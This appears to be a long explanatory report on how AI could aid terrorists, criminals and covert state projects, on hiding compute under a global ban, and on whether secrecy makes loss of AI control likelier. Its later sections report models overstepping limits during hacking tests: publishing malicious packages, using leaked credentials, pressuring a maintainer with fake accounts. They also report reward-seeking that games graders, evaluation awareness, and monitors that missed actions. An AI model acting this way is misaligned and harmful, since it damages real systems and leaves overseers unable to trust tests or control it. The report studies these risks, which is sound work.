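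There is less evidence that AI has helped with attacks, and most of it concerns individuals. After a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only public information, along with warnings. The FBI said in a court filing that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also used an AI chat application to research explosives. Both men could have found much the same information with a search engine, and neither case shows that the attack would have failed without AI.

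The most worrying claim about an organised group is that fighters from Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in Nigeria, have used language models to plan operations, maintain weapons and design bombs. Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm* attributes this finding to researchers at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. It is a single finding, reported second-hand, about conventional weapons the group already uses. No official body has publicly confirmed that a terrorist group used AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

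Criminals have gone further with hacking. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding tool to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies, and to choose what to steal and how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts only after the thefts. A provider can reconstruct misuse of its own service from its logs, as Anthropic did here, but no company would have had those logs if the criminal had used a downloaded model.

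### How much does AI help a novice with biology?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic trial so far. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Working in a real laboratory, they tried five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

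With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect, and there were some signs of one. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62, which would mean it helped them a lot.

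AI helps far more when the task is to answer questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using their full abilities.

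In a trial that Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with the model scored 63% on average, and the group with only the internet scored 25%. Each group had only about ten people, and the trial didn't test whether they could carry out their plans.

The results of the bench trial and the written tests are compatible. A model can explain what to do and why the last attempt went wrong, but the novice still has to keep the cells alive. The bench trial used models from the middle of 2025, and the free models of late 2026 are much stronger, so its results are less reassuring now. A new trial would also have to include people with some training, who may gain more than novices because they can act on good advice.

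### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of what a rich group can do in secret. In the early 1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, more in Russia, and assets that some estimates put as high as $1 billion. It recruited science graduates and bought equipment through its own companies. It was also legally protected as a registered religion, which made the police reluctant to investigate. *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011) describes both of its weapons programmes in detail. Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for the report.

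The cult's biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1995 members released what they believed were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo several times, and nobody is known to have died. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from a rooftop in the city, and neighbours complained about the smell. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) analysed a sample that officials had kept and found a strain that vets use in vaccines and that does not cause anthrax. The cult also had trouble turning its cultures into a spray that people would breathe in. A graduate student in virology led the work, and much of it was outside his experience.

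The chemical programme, run by a trained organic chemist, did kill people. By 1993 he could make a nerve agent in small quantities. The cult then spent tens of millions of dollars on a plant designed to produce it by the tonne, but the plant leaked, injured workers and never operated as planned. The cult's attack on the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of the agent near the cult's compound, and members destroyed most of their stock. When they learned of a coming police raid that March, they hurriedly made a small, impure batch and released it on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed at least 13 people and sent thousands to hospital. A purer agent would probably have killed many more.

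Whether AI would have made the difference is conjecture, but ignorance was one of the obstacles, and AI is good at reducing it. The cult could probably have learned from a current model without safeguards that its strain was harmless, and the model might have helped the engineers work out why their plant kept failing. The cult would still have had to obtain a dangerous strain and repair the leaking plant. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that AI helps least with manual skill.

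The cult's leadership also held back its weapons work. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, imposed deadlines, and the cult gave secret work to people it trusted rather than to those best qualified. AI could partly have made up for this, because an inner circle with a good model would have needed fewer outside experts, and fewer people could then have given the secret away. It would not have hidden the smells, the purchases, the accidents or the deaths in Matsumoto. AI would probably have helped the chemical programme, which was the one that worked, more than the biological one, because the chemists already had the skill to use its advice.

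### What if the best hacking models spread?

Hacking has few of the physical obstacles that stopped Aum. The most recent measure of what the best models can do is AISI's test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its builders followed standard defensive practice and did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 of its completed runs, at a median cost of about $168 per run, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

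Progress has also been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company would be. No security team was watching, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid being caught. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Thesis9 explains that the models began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a foothold, though still without login details. AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. This is appropriate for a forecast about criminals, because a downloaded model would have no effective safeguards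 either.

No open-weight model is known to have reached this level. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete the hardest range on which AISI tested it. But OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, a free equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. If $168 buys a break-in and a ransom demand can exceed $500,000, a criminal could afford thousands of failures for each success. Skilled labour, which now limits how many victims a gang can attack at once, would matter much less.

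Some of this is already possible with free models. When open-source developers fix a flaw, the fix is often public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they also have to get the fixes onto everyone's machines. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

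### Could a drug cartel defeat a global ban?

Companies chose to build the models discussed above and, in some cases, to publish them. Under a global ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, legal developers would stop making better models, and a group that wanted a more powerful one would have to train it. One reader objected to MIRI that Latin American drug cartels might do this, since they have a great deal of money, an interest in unusual technology and a long record of surviving governments that want to destroy them. The reader argued that a ban would leave many AI chips without a legal use and put many researchers out of work, some of whom would defect. If everyone else had stopped, a cartel that built superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over states.

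MIRI called the problem non-trivial and gave two main answers. First, the draft lets owners keep running today's models on monitored chips, so the chips would still be valuable for legal use and owners would have less reason to sell them to a cartel. Governments would also crack down on smuggling, much as they try to keep nuclear material from terrorists. Second, few people know how to build the most advanced models, and MIRI expects social pressure and government efforts against recruitment to keep most of these people away from criminals.

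The answer about chips is weaker than it looks. A researcher at MIRI guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring even under a working agreement. With a thousand of them, a cartel could reach the draft's limit for a training run, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 12 days. Nobody knows how much more computation a superintelligent system would take, but with current methods it would presumably be a great deal. A cartel would also be competing with states for the hidden chips.

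For now, scarce know-how is the stronger barrier to a group building its own AI. Cartels can hire chemists and engineers, but getting close to the frontier took Z.ai, a large company operating openly, several years, and Aum, a secretive group, used its experts badly. This protection weakens as AI systems take over more of the research, because a cartel could then download AI to do some of the work it would otherwise need researchers for. MIRI has acknowledged that widely available AI able to do such research would hurt many plans for a ban, and gives this as a main reason to agree on one soon.

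A cartel would also need a motive to train a superintelligent system. It makes its money from drugs and extortion, and existing models can already help it launder profits and watch its rivals. Training such a system would risk a military response from every government in the agreement, and the cartel might not be able to control the result. Most cartel leaders would probably decide it wasn't worth the risk, but a ban that lasted for decades would have to deter all of them.

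## How capable could a state's hidden project become?

A state could hide far more chips than a drug cartel could. With half a million H100s and two years, it could probably train a model with more compute than any developer has used so far. Overtaking developers who work openly would be much harder, because those developers would have many times as many chips for research. How long it would take depends mostly on how many chips stay hidden and how fast an isolated team could improve its methods, and estimates of both are only guesses.

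### From chips to training compute

The amount of arithmetic that a project can put into training is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for results from other chips.

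*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) used this formula to work out how many chips a covert run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation for 740 days, or about 64 million seconds, each chip performs roughly 5 × 10²² operations, so the run needs about 20,000 chips. This assumes that the chips never stop and that the developers can train with 8-bit numbers, which are quick to process but imprecise. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would perform half as many operations.

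The 740 days come from a calculation of the longest training run worth starting. If a run takes too long, a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. The limit is one divided by the combined yearly growth rate of hardware performance per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. For a world under an agreement like MIRI's, Parshall uses the researcher Robi Rahman's growth rates of 6%, 50% and 3%, which give a limit of about two years. At today's much faster growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. A two-year run would therefore make sense for a hidden project only if an agreement had slowed everyone else down.

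The same two-year run with 500,000 chips instead of 20,000 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or half that with 16-bit numbers. It would draw about 800 megawatts based on Parshall's power figures, so it would be hard to hide in one place.

This is about 6,000 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Comparing it with the largest models is harder, because the leading companies do not usually publish their training compute. To do 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP within four and a half months, an open developer would need about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly an eighth of all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Probably no company has yet used that much compute for one training run. But the hidden model would take two years to finish, and without an agreement, other developers would have advanced further by then.

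### Why matching a model is easier than overtaking its developer

A team that wants to match an existing model knows that its goal is possible and roughly how much compute it takes. It can read published methods, start from open weights and compare its results with the existing model's answers. It may waste some training runs, but it needs few new discoveries.

To get ahead, the team has to find methods that nobody else has. Researchers usually do this by training many small models, each with one change, and seeing which changes help. Most ideas fail, and some that work in small models don't work in large ones. A developer with more chips can test more ideas at once and try more of them at full scale. Total compute therefore matters even when a hidden project has enough for one very large run.

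### The Plan A forecast

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed public estimate of a hidden project's progress. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can audit, pause the most advanced work, and then let it continue slowly. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030.

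In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, largely because chip sales are recorded and big data centres are hard to hide. He adds that a state secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress far outpaces human research. Plan A treats that decade as a deadline for the agreement to achieve its purpose.

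In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and developers use roughly half of them for AI research and development, so the hidden project has about 0.5% of the world's research compute.

These numbers do not quite match, since 1.5% of 200 million is 3 million chips, not 500,000. The scenario's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research agenda, helps to explain the gap. It estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, starting one year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval and assumes that the United States also carries out its side competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for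 later detection. The 98.5% figure therefore implies a hidden share of 1.5%, slightly above the top of the interval, while 500,000 chips is only a third of the median.

Some readers doubted that a hidden project would take as long as a decade. In the version of the scenario where companies race, they reach superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the agreement would have paused them. One reader took the covert branch to mean that a hidden project would get there in about 2044, and asked why one year's work should take it more than ten. An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project would have very little.

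The paper's best guess is that an intelligence explosion goes six times slower with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A rough calculation shows how an explosion that would otherwise take one year could take more than ten. Suppose that the leading open developer has 20 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the world's research compute in 2029, and that the same rule holds for larger and smaller cuts in compute.

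| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Leader's advantage in compute | Time to match one year of the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 40 times | 18 years (7 to 28) |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 13 times | 7.5 years (4 to 10) |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 7 times | 4.4 years (3 to 5.5) |

The paper's forecast is more detailed than this table, which ignores chips that break and methods that the project could copy. Still, the table suggests that "more than a decade" is reasonable for 500,000 chips and doubtful for 3 million. An agreement designed to last ten years would be much safer if inspectors missed 0.25% of the world's chips than if they missed 1.5%.

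Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing their analysis, and they still think more work could significantly improve it. Most of their uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. They also have no good upper limit on how much a hidden project could gain through distillation.

Their confidence about later years also depends on technology that does not exist yet. In the scenario, by 2040 reliable lie detectors and better tools for auditing AI have ruled out a covert project. One author thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors would be developed in a world like the one described. If they were not, he still thinks somebody would very likely detect a project of 500,000 chips, but he is less sure.

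A passage that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog puts the chance that the covert project stays hidden and also progresses fast enough to win at less than 10%, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. The reader objected that China might gain simply by signing, because the agreement would slow the United States whether or not the hidden project succeeded. This is a fair objection to the claim about China's motives, but it doesn't change how fast the hidden project could progress.

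More seriously, the forecast may already be out of date. In an update on 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project concluded that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027. If so, an agreement in 2029 would come too late. An agreement reached just before the explosion would leave cheaters fewer chips to hide, because the world would have far fewer than 200 million. But they would start with AI that could already do much of the research, and would have less left to discover.

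### How does MIRI's guess compare?

MIRI's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents is lower than most of the Plan A range. Under MIRI's agreement, governments would also track new chips from the factory, so the hidden stock would be mainly chips set aside beforehand. A state could also buy many gaming chips and adapt them for AI, though MIRI thinks others would easily notice this. MIRI says that nobody knows the true number.

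However, MIRI's upper figure is more pessimistic as a share of the world's chips. Half a million is about 2% of the compute that existed at the end of 2025, but only 0.25% of the 200 million in Plan A. MIRI wants an agreement soon, while the total is still small. On Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers may already have brought more than 500,000 H100-equivalents into China, although nobody has shown that one project controls them.

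Over two years, 10,000 chips, the low end of MIRI's range, would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 500,000 chips, the high end, would perform fifty times as much. Even the smaller project would pass MIRI's limit for a training run, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about a day and a half, so the limit does little to restrain anyone who has managed to hide that many chips. MIRI is counting instead on the hidden stock being too small for superintelligence, which its author concedes is hard to predict.

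### What could speed up a hidden project?

A hidden project could start with an open-weight model only a few months behind the best public ones, skip most of the initial training and use its chips to improve the model. Stolen weights would put it even closer to the frontier. In Plan A, the participating countries resume building larger models only once they are confident that they can prevent weight theft, which happens by January 2030. The AI Futures Project says that the exact date does not matter much, because the countries could stay paused for longer, but that they would eventually have to agree on whether theft is possible.

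Published methods are harder to contain. Plan A requires developers to publish all their AI research, so that each side can see what the other is doing and companies have less reason to race. Plan A accepts that a covert project could read this research too, and tries to make it less useful to such a project by having legal developers improve their models mainly by using more chips, an approach a hidden project can't copy. It also favors encouraging methods that work only at large scale, because an isolated team would gain little from a technique that needs ten million chips.

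Whether this would work depends on how much progress comes from small experiments. In the early research that MIRI cites, most recent innovations needed only a small cluster, and about two-thirds used less than 10²² FLOP for their experiments. A project with 500,000 chips could run more than 300 experiments of that size every day using a tenth of its chips. A shortage of good ideas would limit this kind of work long before a shortage of chips did, so a large disadvantage in total compute would matter much less than the Plan A calculation implies.

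By contrast, a participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A put the share of progress that depends on scale at about 90%. Both figures could be right, because the first counts innovations and the second is about how much they improve AI. A few methods that pay off only in very large models could account for most of the improvement. MIRI points out that researchers often have to confirm a small result with a much larger run. It proposes that inspectors check the code for any monitored training run above 10²² FLOP against a list of approved techniques. This would stop cheaters from testing new methods at scale on legal chips, though they could still test them on hidden chips.

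Several readers had a different worry, that someone might discover a far more efficient way to train AI. One compared 1.5 million H100s with the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, very roughly as many as a single H100. By that comparison, a hidden project would have plenty of hardware for superhuman AI and would lack only the right method. An author replied that Plan A slows the discovery of new methods for this reason. But no one can predict when such a discovery will come, and a forecast based on past trends would not account for it.

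AI that does research could replace some of the people a hidden project cannot recruit. Running a model with a trillion weights takes about 2 trillion operations for each word fragment it writes. At the speed in Parshall's example, 500,000 chips could produce about 200 million fragments per second, enough for 4 million copies of the model each writing 50 fragments per second. Chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train one, but even at a tenth of that speed the project could run 400,000 copies around the clock.

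It is uncertain how much AI systems could help with a hidden project's research. When MIRI published its guess about chips, the author thought that AI was not yet good enough to drive progress in AI research, but that this might soon change. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A, one of the plan's authors thought that AI companies were close to automating it. A hidden laboratory could probably automate its routine engineering sooner than it could replace its best researchers.

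Better automated researchers would also help developers working openly, who could run many more of them. Automation would therefore ease a hidden project's shortage of people but make its shortage of chips matter more. The project would move faster but might still fall further behind. If an agreement had stopped everyone else, only the project's own speed would matter.

The compute needed for a given capability also falls as methods improve. If efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year, its historical rate, then in three and a half years a project with 10,000 chips could do what takes 500,000 now. If it improves by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes it would under an agreement, that would take almost ten years. Astral Codex Ten warns that an agreement would stop working once developers could train a dangerous model on the kind of computers a university owns, because a few hidden machines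 would then be enough. Slowing research into methods would delay that point but probably not prevent it.

One of Plan A's authors said that if governments banned all frontier AI work for a long time, a covert project with 100,000 chips might make its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient between 2030 and 2040. It might then be only a few years from automating AI research completely. Rahman's assumption of 50% improvement a year compounds to about 58 times over ten years, which is within that range. The same project would matter much less under Plan A, because legal developers would keep improving their models and stay ahead of it. The author did not think the outcome was obvious in either case.

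### What could slow it down?

Chips wear out, and a hidden project might be unable to replace them, so MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to shrink over time. It knows of no good estimate of how fast. One reader of Plan A guessed that most AI chips break after about five years, and could not remember the supplement addressing this.

If that guess is right, it limits the total computation the project could ever do. Half a million H100s running for five years at Parshall's speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, including all experiments and all use of the finished model. In Plan A, the 100 million H100-equivalents that legal developers use for research could do as much in nine days. A hidden project that needed eighteen years would have no working chips for most of that time. Its owners could make the chips last longer by running them less, but this would slow the project.

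Parshall estimates that a technician has to work on each group of 16 chips about once a year, so 500,000 chips would need more than 30,000 repairs a year, or about 85 a day. A state could employ enough technicians, but each would be another person who knew about the project.

Getting new chips would be difficult under a working agreement, because inspectors would be watching the factories and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China is trying to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype, but it had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. A state that succeeded would still have to hide a factory as well as a data centre, unless it could secretly take chips from a declared factory. But even a small, steady supply would let the project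 continue after its original chips wore out.

The shortage of researchers could be just as serious. MIRI guesses that without the 500 most important researchers, methods would improve at a third of the present pace. That implies a gain of about 1.4 times a year instead of three, close to the rate Rahman assumes. Both MIRI's and Rahman's figures describe the whole field, but a hidden laboratory would have only some of the remaining researchers. They could not discuss their work with outsiders, and under an agreement that restricted research they would find few new results to read. Unless AI could make up for these disadvantages, the laboratory would probably improve its methods more slowly than 1.4 times a year.

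With fewer researchers, a hidden project would take longer to find better methods, and more of its chips would break in the meantime. It would therefore be most dangerous in its first few years, when it had the most working chips and its staff still knew the latest methods. If it had not built AI that could improve itself in those years, it would need a breakthrough or new supplies to do so.

### Should governments build a copy to find out?

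Once open developers had stopped, the governments enforcing a ban would gradually become less able to judge what a hidden project could do. Some critics of MIRI's agreement therefore suggest that international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a covert project might have. Its progress would show roughly how far cheaters could have got.

MIRI's main objection is that the shadow project might create the system that the ban is meant to prevent. If international supervision could make developing superintelligence safe, governments could allow supervised development instead of banning it. MIRI's reply compares the idea at some points to chasing a ghost off a cliff and at others to security testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems. It takes no firm position, because knowing nothing about a possible rival for decades would also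 be dangerous, and it would leave the decision to negotiators.

The authorities could reduce the risk by stopping the project at an agreed level of capability, well short of superintelligence. They would then learn how quickly a hidden team could reach that level, though not what would happen afterwards. They would also have to protect any methods they discovered, since stolen methods could save a real covert project years of work.

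The result would depend on how many chips the shadow project had, and MIRI's range runs from 10,000 to 500,000. Too few chips would make the result falsely reassuring, while too many would make the shadow project larger and more dangerous than any cheater's. Plan A avoids some of this difficulty because legal developers continue to work with far more chips than a covert project could have. Their models would give a rough upper limit on what a covert project could do, unless it had found a much better method.

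## Does secrecy make it more likely that an AI system escapes human control?

At the same level of capability, secrecy probably makes an AI system more likely to escape human control. Nobody has publicly documented a hidden AI project losing control of its system, so the evidence comes from companies that work fairly openly and from accidents in other kinds of secret programme. A hidden project might still be safer than an open one if a shortage of chips kept its systems weak.

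### The argument step by step

A misaligned AI escapes control only if its developers build it, fail to notice the misalignment and give it enough access or authority to do lasting harm. Secrecy could make all three more likely. An AI that had escaped from any project might also run undetected on undeclared compute.

| Step | Why secrecy might make it more likely | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
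| Developers build a misaligned system | Fewer safety researchers, pressure to catch up | One documented trade-off at an open company |
| They fail to notice | No outside evaluators, no incident reporting | Several cases from 2026, all at open organisations |
| They give it power anyway | Leaders hear less bad news, AI fills in for missing staff | Analogy with secret weapons programmes |
| It finds somewhere to run | Chips that no inspector knows about | Arithmetic and conjecture |

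Modest increases in the chance of each step multiply, because all of the first three steps have to happen. Suppose that in an open project each step has a 20% chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If secrecy raises each figure to 30%, the result is 2.7%, more than three times as high. But if the hidden project's system is too weak to do lasting harm in four cases out of five, the risk falls to about 0.5%, below the open project's 0.8%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

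### How an open company built a reckless model

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

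In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called all of this a simulation. Anthropic accepted that explanation in July and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then restarted the model from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue its task.

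The models did not pursue goals of their own, and Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or evade oversight. The incidents are therefore good evidence that developers can build a model that ignores limits, but not that any model has tried to take power.

Anthropic also says that leaving out some training exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the misalignment. In these exercises, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for stopping. There was weak evidence that early versions of the exercises made the model lazy, so Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable. That version had done slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation.

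A hidden team trying to catch up would face choices like this with fewer safety researchers to argue for caution. If it were short of chips, it might never train the second version, so it would have nothing to compare with the first. This is an inference from one company's experience, and that company was not operating in secret when it made the mistake.

### Why tests can miss the problem

Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. One of its monitoring systems, which uses another AI model to review records afterwards, would probably have missed the worst incident too. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

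Other testers have found similar behaviour. AISI (2026) reported that during one of its hacking tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test for AISI. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was worse.

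Training can also produce a model that behaves well mainly because it predicts that it will be rewarded for doing so. In post-training, an automated grader scores the model's work, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring work more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to predict what the grader will score highly and produce that. If the grader reliably gives high scores to what the developers want, the graded work will look the same in both cases.

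*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

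A model from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a model from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later model's behavior therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Both models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe a released product, but they may be closer to how a model used by a rushed project would behave.

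A model like this could pass a safety test by giving the testers what they want. It can do that deliberately only if it recognises the test, and recent models often suspect they are being tested. In AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

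A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily cheat. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a real choice by the model in 43% of audit records. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without it, the model might have behaved worse or much the same.

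Companies that publish their findings have all these problems. A hidden project would have them too, and its leaders would be less likely to learn that a good test result meant little.

### What outsiders add

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A hidden project could do all three with its own staff, but it would have more trouble getting an opinion from people whose careers do not depend on the project.

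Some companies now share secrets with outsiders to get such opinions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its conclusions, although Anthropic can require some redactions.

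This is a large change from earlier arrangements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier terms. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not ask for any redactions.

Access during development matters because a model can do damage long before its release. In July, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught this. Apollo Research has since sent a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models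 to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited the team's work.

Outsiders still see less than employees do. METR could publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, set out in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the arrangement appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

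One case suggests that even preparing for outside scrutiny can make a company search more thoroughly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and found three incidents. That search had missed a set of records, which employees came across in August while collecting material to share with METR, an outside organization. Those records led them to a fourth incident before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

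Public reports of incidents also help other developers. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other developers to check their own records. AISI reported its incident on 4 August. Anthropic later built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack and tested its models on it. None of its released models attacked, but a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

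A hidden project could read these reports, so it would still get some of the benefit. But it could not ask other laboratories whether they had seen the same strange behaviour, and outsiders could not tell it that it had misunderstood an incident of its own. Anthropic misunderstood its worst incident for about six weeks, even with many more people looking than a hidden project would have.

### Who tells the leaders?

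A hidden project may also be quicker to give its system power. If it can't recruit enough researchers, it will probably have AI do more of their work, including work on the next model, while having few people to check the system. Apollo Research lists a misaligned model tampering with its own successor as an example of a severe risk. A company working openly could be just as reckless, but it would have more choice because it could hire researchers more easily.

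Leaders could still stop if someone told them about a problem. Whether anyone would tell them depends on the people and institutions involved, and the best evidence on this comes from a Soviet germ weapons laboratory.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory's purpose was secret, and making biological weapons there was illegal because the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

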